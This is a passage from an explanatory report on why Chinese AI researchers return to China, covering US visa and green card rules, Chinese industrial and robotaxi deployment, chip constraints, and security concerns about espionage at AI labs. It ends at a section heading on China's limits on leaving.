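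Founding a company is harder still. The H-1B requires a sponsoring employer. Founders can now sponsor themselves through their own company, but USCIS limits the first approval and the first renewal to 18 months each. Investors may reasonably worry that a chief executive's right to work will expire before the next funding round. Sheehan and Zhuang found that three of the 87 researchers still at US institutions had founded start-ups, compared with two of the ten who had gone to China. These numbers are tiny, and generous Chinese investors could explain the difference as well as visas could. Still, researchers who want to start a company have more to gain from giving up the wait for a green card than those content to stay at a company like Google.

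The wait becomes easier once the researcher can file the final application, called adjustment of status. It converts a temporary status into permanent residence without a trip abroad. The State Department publishes a second, later set of cutoff dates for filing it, and USCIS decides each month whether to accept them. USCIS is accepting them in December 2026, so Chinese applicants can file if their priority date is before 1 July 2024 in EB-1 or 1 January 2023 in EB-2, according to World Journal's *2026年12月綠卡排期幾停滯* (2026). While the application is pending, they may qualify for a travel document and a work permit that isn't tied to one employer, according to National Law Review's *November 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). After 180 days, those with an employer's petition can generally move to a similar job without starting again.

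USCIS accepted the later cutoffs in April 2026 but stopped in May, so many people who could have filed in April no longer could, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases May 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). USCIS was accepting them again by October, so a researcher who was slow to gather the paperwork in April could lose half a year.

### Why a trip home is risky

A visa lets its holder travel to the United States and ask to enter, while a separate permission, called status, lets them stay. A researcher whose visa has expired can therefore keep working lawfully while their status is valid, but normally needs a new visa to return from a trip to China. Chinese H-1B holders have generally received visas valid for one year, even when their status lasts three, so most visits home require another application. Consular officers can also hold an application for "administrative processing",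 a further check with no fixed deadline. They are more likely to do this when the applicant works in a technical field with military uses.

Jeff Li, the former Microsoft employee who feared he would not be able to re-enter the United States, told The Wall Street Journal that to stay there he had to work in computer science, the subject of his master's degree. According to Mint's text of the report, he no longer had to worry about renewing a visa once he was in Beijing. Li also said that his friends in America now have green cards and houses but not much flexibility in their careers. If he is right, a green card would not have solved everything that bothered him.

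Li left at the end of 2021, so the stricter rules that came later did not cause his fear. Sheehan and Zhuang trace long delays in renewing Chinese researchers' visas back to 2018, and several researchers told them that customs officials had confiscated and searched electronic devices. Flights between the two countries remained scarce after China reopened in 2023, and in late 2025 the daily number was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

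In 2025 the State Department made visa renewal harder for almost everyone. It stopped scheduling student visa interviews for about three weeks from late May, while it prepared to examine applicants' social media. From September it required interviews for most renewals, including many it had previously handled by post. It also told people to apply in their country of nationality or residence, so a Chinese researcher in Seattle could no longer count on renewing in Vancouver. In December the department extended the social media checks to H-1B applicants. Consulates postponed many appointments, especially in India, and Business Insider reported that law firms working for Google and Apple had advised staff to avoid leaving the country if they would need a new visa to return.

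These delays can lead researchers to return in two ways. Someone who flies to Shanghai for a wedding and then waits four months for a visa may take a job there or lose the one in California. Probably more often, people stop travelling. A researcher with ageing parents can accept that for a year or two, but during a six-year wait for an EB-1 green card, they may have to choose between moving back and missing their parents' last years.

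### Rules that single out Chinese students and researchers

Unlike the rules above, Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, applies only to Chinese nationals. It bars entry on student (F) and exchange (J) visas for graduate study or research by people who have studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The proclamation describes the strategy as an effort to acquire foreign technology, particularly critical and emerging technology, for the Chinese military. Undergraduates and green card holders are exempt. The proclamation has no end date, and the Biden administration kept it.

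Trump justified the rule by saying that the Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdocs to collect intellectual property. Officials can apply it because of a student's links to certain organisations, without evidence that the student has done anything wrong. The State Department has never published a full list of these organisations, but universities generally assume that they include the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, which have close ties to the defence industry and also train many computer scientists.

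The department said in September 2020 that it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, and it refused nearly 2,000 applications in fiscal 2021. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the about 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate programs in science and engineering each year. These figures cover all technical fields and leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

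Most of the people the proclamation stops never reach an American laboratory, so they add to the number who stay in China rather than the number who return. The exceptions are students who go home halfway through a doctorate and can't get back. The proclamation doesn't cover the H-1B, so it doesn't apply to a Beihang graduate who finishes a doctorate in Texas and changes to that status without leaving the country. It can also affect supervisors. Zhang Kai, a structural biologist who left Yale for the University of Science and Technology of China in early 2026, told the Journal that one of his doctoral students had been restricted from entering the United States during Trump's first term. He gave this as an example of the political environment getting tougher.

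On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields", and would examine new applications from China and Hong Kong more closely. Rubio did not define the fields, though AI would be an obvious candidate. Party membership is a poor test of whether a student poses a danger, since the party has about 100 million members and recruits heavily at leading universities.

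Trump soon softened the policy. In June 2025 he said Chinese students would remain welcome as part of a trade understanding, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, more than twice the number then in the country. The State Department said that month that it had revoked more than 6,000 visas from students of all nationalities during the year, mostly for overstays and crimes. In December 2025 KrASIA reported that the administration had begun revoking the visas of students with ties to China's government, but gave no number.

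Even a few revocations can influence people choosing a first job. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that O-1 holders "should be OK", but was not sure what Trump would do. Another, at the University of Florida, works on sensors with military applications and was debating whether to seek permanent residence and a job in the American defence industry. The security rules are meant to catch people like that student, though an American defence company might badly want to keep them.

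Sheehan accepts that nobody can know what share of Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage. He argues that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that losses through theft are very unlikely to match that contribution. This is a persuasive argument against excluding Chinese researchers in general, but a weaker one against narrow checks on people with military ties, because one stolen design could matter far more to a government than its share of published research would suggest.

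The number of people from China living in the United States on study, work and similar visas fell every year from fiscal 2022 to 2024, according to DHS data cited by Mint. The decline began before Rubio's announcement, and some of it may come from people who obtained green cards and were no longer counted.

### The May 2026 memo on green cards

On 21 May 2026 USCIS changed its guidance on the last stage of the green card process. Its memo, *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace* (2026), describes granting a green card to someone already in the country as "extraordinary" relief. It tells officers to treat an applicant's failure to leave at the end of a temporary stay as highly relevant, and to weigh family ties, immigration history and character before deciding. A press release the next day went further, saying that people in the country temporarily must go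 home to apply except in extraordinary circumstances, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Reframes Adjustment of Status as 'Extraordinary' Relief* (2026).

If applied strictly, this would have hurt Chinese researchers more than most. They would have had to leave their jobs for an interview at a consulate in China, without knowing when they could return. They would also have lost the chance to file early, because consulates use only the stricter cutoffs. In December 2026, early filing gives Chinese applicants an 11-month advantage in EB-1 and a 15-month advantage in EB-2.

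The government retreated within days. DHS called the memo a reminder of discretion that officers had always had, and a USCIS spokesperson said that applicants who provide an economic benefit or serve the national interest could probably continue as before. Barnes & Thornburg's *USCIS Changes, And Changes Again, Its Approach To Adjustments Of Status* (2026) found no new trend of refusals more than a month later, though officers had begun asking applicants about the subject at interviews. The memo makes an exception for "dual intent" visas such as the H-1B, whose holders may openly plan to settle, but a footnote adds that holding such a visa is not enough on its own to earn approval. The exception does not cover students on F-1 visas.

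In August USCIS gave officers more freedom to refuse applications without first asking for missing evidence. A group including the American Association of University Professors sued over both policies on 5 October. Hindustan Times' *US green card rules lawsuit* (2026) reports that one plaintiff, a Salvadoran woman who has lived in the United States since 1998, was refused in September even though USCIS had found her eligible to apply. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy memorandum characterizing adjustment of status* (2026) lists the complaint but no ruling.

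The memo came out six weeks after headhunters reported about 30 moves in April, so it cannot have influenced any of them. The visa rules of 2025 and the falling approval rates came early enough to affect some of them. The memo also matters little so far to Chinese students who graduated in 2026, because they will need years to reach the filing stage. It could have unsettled established researchers with priority dates from before mid-2024, who had almost reached the end of the queue.

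None of this pushes out a researcher who has permanent residence or citizenship. Lu Wuyuan, a medical scientist, was an American citizen when he moved from Maryland to Shanghai in 2020 after a federal investigation of his ties to China. A green card can make a move easier to try, since its holder can usually come back within a year, or within two with a re-entry permit. After a longer absence, the government may decide that the holder has given up residence, and a returnee who later wanted to work in California again might have to start over with a new petition.

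## How fast Chinese industry puts AI to use

Visa rules can force a researcher out of the United States, but the speed of Chinese industry might be a reason to choose China over Canada or Britain. The Financial Times argues that researchers' work reaches products, factories and users sooner in China, and that some people move there for this reason.

A researcher could notice differences between the two countries in how quickly a design becomes working hardware, how soon the authorities allow its use in public, and how much data comes back from users. China is well ahead on hardware. Public approval times and user data are harder to judge, but in robotaxis, where both countries publish figures, the United States is ahead on most measures.

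### When a robot breaks

Suppose a gear in a humanoid robot's knee cracks during a walking test. The engineers have to work out why it failed, change the drawing, and have a machine shop make a new gear before they can fit it and test again. In Shenzhen the shop may be an hour's drive away, so an engineer can take the broken gear there and discuss the problem in person. A team in California may depend on the same shop but would also have to wait for shipping and customs.

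The number of tests a team can run in a year is roughly:

tests per year = working days ÷ (days of testing before a failure + days of repair)

If a robot breaks after every five days of testing, a team that repairs it in one day completes about 42 tests in 250 working days, while a team that takes ten days completes about 17. If the robot runs for 60 days before it fails, the faster team completes about four tests and the slower team about three and a half. A nearby supplier that shortens repairs therefore matters most early in a project, when prototypes break often.

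These repair times are invented for illustration, and Steve Hsu, who advised robotics engineers to be in Shenzhen, gave no measured times either. The city's 100 or more humanoid robot companies help explain the speed, because together they can keep a specialised maker of joints or motors in business, which one customer could not. A Californian team can reduce its delays by keeping spare parts or using a 3D printer, but spares don't help when a part needs a new design, which is common with prototypes.

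Chinese suppliers are also cheaper. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. At those prices, a start-up with a fixed budget could buy parts for nearly three times as many robots by using Chinese suppliers.

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, including more than 5,000 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree. It put Tesla and its American rival Figure AI at about 150 each. The gap is partly due to strategy, since Unitree sells small, cheap robots to universities and entertainers, while Tesla has kept its robots mostly for its own use. Hsu's advice to go to China is probably right, but it seems too narrow in its choice of city, since AgiBot is in Shanghai and Unitree is in Hangzhou.

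Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford's yearly report, notes that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes or washing dishes. Building robots quickly lets an engineer in Shenzhen test more ideas for improving that figure, but a product that ordinary families want may still be years away.

### Robots in factories

Factories are a larger and older market. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry association. The United States installed nearly 38,500, up 12% on the year before, according to a summary of the same report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. China therefore installed a little over nine times as many. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the slightly older figures in the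 2026 AI Index, 295,000 for China and 34,200 for the United States, as a lead of nearly nine times.

Much of this lead comes from the size of Chinese manufacturing. China has more than 100 million factory workers and the United States fewer than 13 million. Each country installed roughly three new robots per thousand factory workers in 2025, so Chinese factories are not automating much faster than American ones. But China has far more factories, which gives someone selling robots there more potential customers within a day's travel.

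The robot counts are also a poor measure of how fast AI research reaches factories. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car, and need no machine learning. The counts are better evidence of demand for the next generation of robots, since a factory that already has engineers to maintain welding arms will find it easier to try a machine that can recognise and sort loose parts. In 2025, installations rose 38% in Chinese car plants and 44% in metal and machinery.

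Chinese brands supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, but the International Federation of Robotics found that installations of foreign brands grew faster, by 27% compared with 15% for Chinese brands. A researcher can evidently sell to Chinese factories without working for a Chinese company, although being there makes it easier to learn what the factories need.

### Robotaxis and permission to use the roads

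Driverless taxis are a good test of the wider claim because they need government permission and the largest operators in both countries publish figures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

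Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese robotaxi service. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or about 246,000 a week. That is close to the previous autumn's figure, which Baidu and Uber put at more than 250,000 a week. Baidu's results for the next two quarters give no ride totals, so the current number could be higher or lower.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go |
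|---|---|---|
| Weekly rides | More than 500,000 (November 2026) | About 246,000 (average for January to March 2026) |
| Cities | 14 (September 2026) | 30 worldwide, including test sites (October 2026) |
| Distance driven, July to September 2026 | About 54 million km in California alone | About 34 million km worldwide |
| Total distance without a human driver | About 435 million km (to June 2026) | More than 240 million km (to August 2026) |

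Apollo Go leads only in the number of cities, and in some of them, such as London, it is still testing with safety operators on board. Waymo's distance also needs some correction, because 47.9% of its miles in California that quarter carried no passenger, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Even so, Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, so it probably gives more rides in California alone than Apollo Go gave worldwide in early 2026.

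A full count of Chinese robotaxis would include smaller operators. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026) reports that the company aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year. It now runs driverless cars across more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou. These companies can add cars cheaply because China's electric vehicle industry already makes most of what they need.

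Both governments interrupted robotaxi services in 2026. On 31 March more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report, says that three government agencies then called in officials from cities with robotaxis, and regulators stopped issuing new licences nationwide. Even companies not involved in the breakdown could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or enter new cities, though Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares the breakdown to a less dramatic one that Waymo had in San Francisco in December 2025.

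The freeze lasted about three months. By late July regulators had begun issuing permits again in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and Shenzhen had lowered its barriers to entry and was considering opening the whole city to robotaxis. The halt appears to have slowed Apollo Go, whose total distance rose from over 330 million kilometres in May to over 350 million by mid-August, according to the results Baidu published that month. By the end of October the total had passed 390 million, according to Baidu, so the fleet covered about twice the distance in slightly less time.

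Regulators had stopped approvals before, for several months, after residents of Wuhan protested in 2024 that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A researcher who moves to China to escape slow regulators could still have a project delayed for months by a protest or another company's fault.

California took narrower action on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around highway patrol cars in San Francisco. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. It probably lost some customers because of the earlier pause, which lasted from May to late July. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000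 in June, then jumped in September.

This evidence doesn't clearly show which government allows new technology faster. Chinese cities can open large areas by order, and the central government can close them to newcomers just as fast. In the United States, a company deals with one state at a time, which is slower at first, but one company's mistake in Phoenix doesn't stop a rival from expanding in Texas.

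Chatbots are a clearer case in which American companies need less permission. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The United States requires no equivalent national approval. A researcher at a Californian lab could therefore see a new chatbot feature reach users within days of finishing it, while a researcher in Beijing may have to wait for the feature to pass a censorship review.

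### What comes back from users

Deployment also speeds up research by showing what goes wrong. If a robotaxi hesitates at an unfamiliar barrier, the company can retrieve the recording, find similar cases, retrain the software and send the new version to the fleet. More driving produces more rare events that engineers cannot easily invent. Waymo's cars have driven nearly twice as far without a human driver as Apollo Go's, so by this measure Waymo's engineers have more to learn from.

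The amount of driving data is an imperfect measure of its value. Software learns less from a hundred trips on the same quiet road than from one trip through a market in the rain. Chinese streets, with their scooters and delivery riders, may supply more of these difficult cases. But Waymo's engineers would still have to make their cars handle American construction zones, however much data others collected in Wuhan.

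Robotics companies need deployment more, because the internet contains vast amounts of text but little data on things like how much force a hand needs to pick up a tomato. They collect this data by having people guide robots through tasks or by putting robots to work. In January 2025 a state-backed centre in Shanghai opened a site to gather it by training more than 100 humanoids from several manufacturers. China's lead in humanoid production should give its researchers more machines for collecting data, if companies share what they gather or have large fleets of their own.

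### The AI Plus policy and business use

Chinese companies are adopting AI in response to government pressure as well as customer demand. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for "AI Plus", a policy of putting AI into existing industries and public services. The plan covers six areas, including science, manufacturing, consumer goods and government. It aims for the use of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

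Local officials have reason to help companies that can show progress towards those targets. A researcher with a working inspection system for factories may find a city willing to arrange a trial, offer an office and introduce the first customers. But a target for use can also reward a factory for installing a system that its staff ignore. The plan doesn't specify exactly how officials should calculate the 70%, so reaching it may not mean much.

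Chinese organisations were more likely than American ones to use generative AI but less likely to have fully implemented it, according to a 2024 survey of 1,600 business decision-makers worldwide by SAS, an American software company. In China, 83% of respondents said their organisations used generative AI and 19% said they had fully implemented it, compared with 65% and 24% in the United States. The survey predates the spread of AI agents, and respondents may have had different ideas of what full implementation means. If the pattern still holds, a researcher in China would have less trouble finding a company to try a new tool, but not necessarily one that would come to rely on it.

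The general public appears to use generative AI more in China than in the United States. The state-run China Internet Network Information Center put the share of people using it in China at 36.5% in June 2025. Lynch gives 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th in the world. The two figures come from different methods, so the real gap may be smaller.

Adoption also depends on whether businesses will pay for AI. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American businesses are more willing to pay for AI that makes their staff productive, so many Chinese developers of such products look for customers abroad. Yao had just chosen to work in China and had little reason to overstate the appeal of the American market.

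### The shortage of chips

Researchers who train large language models depend more on computing power than on factories. A large training run uses thousands of advanced chips for weeks, and the team tests many ideas on smaller models beforehand. When chips are scarce, researchers wait longer to learn whether an idea works, much as the robotics engineer in California waits for a gear.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules slightly and began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Chinese officials, who want companies to buy domestic chips, also held up some purchases. Chinese companies have partly worked around the shortage by renting data centres in south-east Asia and designing models that need less computing.

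Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke at the same conference as Yao about how the shortage affects research. Lin said American companies devote huge amounts of computing to the next generation of models, while most of Alibaba's goes to serving existing customers. Fast adoption can therefore hinder some researchers, because a product that quickly becomes popular takes chips away from the people trying to improve it. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao said China's chances depend partly on chipmaking equipment.

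All of them had something to gain from asking for more chips, but company accounts also suggest strong demand. Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips rose 191% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Baidu reports that customers were paying in advance and signing longer contracts. Fear of a shortage could explain this, but so could growing use of AI. Baidu expects its new Kunlunxin M100 chip to be ready for volume production by the end of 2026. It designed the M100 mainly for inference (running finished models), so the chip could free others for training but would not replace the best Nvidia chips for that work.

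Electricity is one advantage China has. Rogelberg quotes the energy analyst David Fishman, who says the country's spare generating capacity has never fallen below 80%, while ageing American power grids may delay new data centres. Cheap, plentiful power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips in larger numbers, if they can get enough.

American companies can spend far more on computing than Chinese ones. Meta forecast in January 2026 that it would invest between $115 billion and $135 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure. A few weeks earlier, ByteDance, among the biggest spenders in China, was reportedly planning to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion). The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Lynch cautions that this understates Chinese spending because government funds also invest heavily.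 They put an estimated $912 billion into industries of all kinds, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

These totals don't show how many chips an individual researcher would control. A junior scientist at Meta might wait behind hundreds of colleagues for chips, while the head of a team at ByteDance can decide which experiments go first. A recruit with a strong offer can negotiate for a guaranteed share, which could be worth more than a higher salary to someone who trains large models.

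Chinese teams have also made very good models despite the shortage. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by only 39 points in the Arena rankings, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. On the usual scoring scale, that means people would prefer Anthropic's model about 56% of the time. Dola-Seed came from the ByteDance division that hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind. The rankings measure which answers people like, so they may miss weaknesses in long or difficult work. Still, Wu's experience suggests that a returnee can do research near the frontier.

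### Which researchers gain from moving

People who build robots, as Roger Jiang does, have a good reason to move to China for the speed of its industry, especially if they are still testing prototypes. So do engineers who adapt AI to factories, because they need to visit customers often and China has more factories.

Self-driving researchers have a weaker case for returning. Waymo already provides more rides than Apollo Go's last published total, so its researchers would probably have less data to work with if they left. Researchers who don't work at Waymo might still prefer a growing Chinese operator to a small American one. But they would want to examine any offer of shares closely, since Pony AI's shares fell about 72% between the start of 2026 and late November, even though the company was growing rapidly.

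Researchers who train large models mostly have more reason to stay in the United States, unless a Chinese employer can promise them enough chips. Chinese industry's speed in putting AI to use may still explain part of Yao's move. In a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, Yao argued that finding useful problems and testing AI on them would matter more from then on than inventing new training methods. Tencent owns WeChat, which more than a billion people use to talk, pay and shop. Someone with Yao's view could reasonably want to work there, even with fewer chips than OpenAI had.

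## How US–China rivalry affects the choice

The rivalry between the United States and China can both encourage and discourage a return. American suspicion of Chinese scientists gives some of them a reason to leave. Others have a reason to stay because China's new limits on foreign travel make a move home harder to undo.

### Investigations of Chinese scientists

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. Prosecutors also used it against university scientists who had failed to declare Chinese posts or money, usually charging them with fraud or false statements. By late 2021 MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases, in which nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, though many of the others were in China,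 where US authorities could not arrest them.

Several cases against professors failed. FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 on allegations that he had left Chinese links out of a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. The Justice Department ended the programme, known as the China Initiative, in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, head of the department's national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

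The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, began its own inquiries in 2018. It wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding Chinese grants or jobs, and the universities had to investigate them. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the letters had named 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs. Universities found some support for NIH's concerns in most of these cases, but the offence was often failing to disclose work that had once been routine.

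Lu Wuyuan, who studied cancer and HIV at the University of Maryland, was among the scientists NIH investigated. He came to the United States in 1990 to study at Purdue University, became an American citizen, won tenure and raised two sons in the country. Lu told The Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that Maryland had known about and encouraged his work with Chinese universities, so he expected the inquiry to end quickly. When it was still going on after two years, he resigned and joined Fudan University in Shanghai. Immigration status and pay played no part in his departure, which makes it one of the clearest cases of suspicion alone driving a scientist out.

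Such investigations worried many more scientists than they targeted. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9% of the other scientists surveyed. These answers don't show how often profiling happened, but researchers' beliefs about it affect where they decide to live.

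It is less clear that the investigations drove out many AI researchers. They fell most heavily on people with federal grants, which an engineer at Google would not have. Of the 100 AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed for six years, 87 were still at US institutions at the end, even though the China Initiative ran for more than two of those years. Damien Ma's finding that Chinese-origin researchers became a larger share of the American AI workforce between 2022 and 2025 is consistent with this. But as EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes, many of those people chose America years ago, so the effects of recent policy may not have appeared yet.

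### Purdue's refusals

Universities can also turn Chinese students away on their own initiative. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, reports that Purdue withdrew more than 100 graduate offers in spring 2025, the vast majority of them to Chinese students, under a policy that particularly affected computer science and mathematics. The number is uncertain, and a student who gave Inside Higher Ed (2025) a similar figure, "at least 100", had seen it on social media.

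The student's own story is better evidence. He had a master's degree from an American university and had already moved to Purdue's campus, signed a lease and turned down other offers when the admissions office refused him. The only reason given in the letter was that admission was competitive. He feared he would lose his visa along with the place. If he had gone back to China, he would have been an unwilling returnee.

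The refusals came shortly after members of Congress asked Purdue for details of its Chinese students. In its reply, Purdue University (2025) reported 1,144 Chinese doctoral students on its main campus, 20.5% of doctoral students there. A later congressional report cited Purdue as an example in its case for tighter limits on such students. According to Indiana Public Radio's *Congressional report cites Purdue in push for tighter limits on Chinese students*, some of Purdue's Chinese partner universities have links to China's defence industry. The timing suggests that Purdue was responding to political pressure, though the university has not said so.

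Purdue University denies banning anyone. In its *Clarification on admissions in light of recent misreporting in certain media* (2026), it pointed to the offers it was then making and said it welcomed a larger share of students who apply from inside the United States. It treated applicants abroad who are bound by the national security laws of "countries of concern" as a separate group. A university can hold such applicants to a much stricter standard without a formal ban. Turning them away could also leave Purdue with fewer research and teaching assistants, since 81% of its roughly 1,400 Chinese graduate students hold staff appointments, typically in those roles.

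### Access, hiring and promotion at AI companies

Rivalry affects researchers at AI companies most directly by cutting off their access to the models. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

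The order covered every nationality, so British researchers lost access as well as Chinese ones. But green card holders don't count as foreign persons under these rules, and people born in China wait far longer than most for a green card. A similar order in 2029 would probably exempt a British researcher affected by this one but not a Chinese colleague, who would still be waiting for a green card. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees throughout the industry from the most advanced models, until companies objected. A foreign researcher who specialises in training such models could reasonably wonder whether they will still be allowed to do that work in three years.

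The evidence on hiring is mostly opinion. Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, said on a podcast in November 2026 that Anthropic doesn't like to hire Chinese people and that OpenAI has many more of them. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* contrasts this with a Chinese press report that several graduates of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, had joined Anthropic that year. A few hires would rule out a complete ban but not a preference against Chinese candidates, which would show up only in figures on how many apply and how many get offers.

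A company's public statements can also lead researchers to leave. In September 2025 Anthropic closed its services to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-owned companies and described China as an adversarial nation. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (and is not the Yao Shunyu who joined Tencent), left for Google DeepMind that month. In a blog post, he attributed about 40% of his decision to disagreement with what he called the company's anti-China statements.

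Yao changed employers but stayed in the United States. A researcher offended by one company can find a comparable job nearby. A federal rule is harder to avoid because it applies at every American employer. Government action is therefore more likely than a single lab's hostile statements to make researchers leave the country.

In China, such statements seem to help companies keep their researchers. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he had chosen the company and stayed partly because it releases its models openly, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes overwhelming support for his post on Chinese technology forums. Posts like this deserve some caution because they publicly declare loyalty to an employer, but Liu also wrote frankly that AI would soon do the job better.

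Complaints about promotion are common among returnees and hard to check. An AI scholar told The Wall Street Journal that he had suffered racial discrimination while being shut out of programmes for underrepresented minorities. Zhang Kai, the biologist who left Yale, spoke of "invisible restrictions" on Chinese researchers who want to lead ambitious projects. Some Chinese researchers do reach senior posts; Wu Yonghui, for example, was a vice president at Google before joining ByteDance. A fair test would compare the promotion records of Chinese and other employees who joined at the same level and performed similarly, but no company has published such a comparison.

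Distrust can also affect which employer in China a researcher chooses. A Princeton student considering joining ByteDance described a rumour to Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished. The rumour was that staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. If so, the student said, it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company. Without this distrust, American companies with offices in China might have kept some of the researchers who wanted to go home.

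### The security case

American companies have good reason to worry about theft. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China, and a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026. Lopes (2024), in *OpenAI melhora processo de recrutamento por temer espiões chineses*, reports that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen applicants and staff more closely. H.R. McMaster, a former US national security adviser, called the threat from Chinese intelligence real and persistent. McMaster has advised companies on the risk and also advises Strider, which sells tools for detecting it.

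Even a loyal researcher can be a security risk, because Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work and officials can pressure an engineer in California through parents in China. One theft could do great damage even if nearly every Chinese employee is honest, because a rival that obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would avoid most of the cost of training.

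Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He called for mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the aerospace industry. He offered no evidence for the spying claim, which Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

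Even if Coxon is right, this would be a weak argument for refusing to hire Chinese nationals. Suppose the two companies employ 1,000 of them between them, and each has the same small chance of being a spy, independently of the others. For there to be a 90% chance of at least one spy, each person's chance has to satisfy:

1 − (1 − chance)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9

A ban would remove more than 400 honest employees for every spy, because spies would make up only about 0.23% of those removed. It would also miss any spy with an American passport.

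Limits on what each employee can access are easier to defend. Dario Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive training to run on computers with strict access controls, which protect against a thief of any nationality. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that the government publish clear rules for vetting, with the closest checks on people who handle model weights, unreleased models or tests involving weapons. A letter from the Commerce Department can now stop a Chinese researcher's work overnight. Such a researcher might find vetting unpleasant, but someone who passed it would at least know what work they were allowed to do.

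### China's limits on leaving

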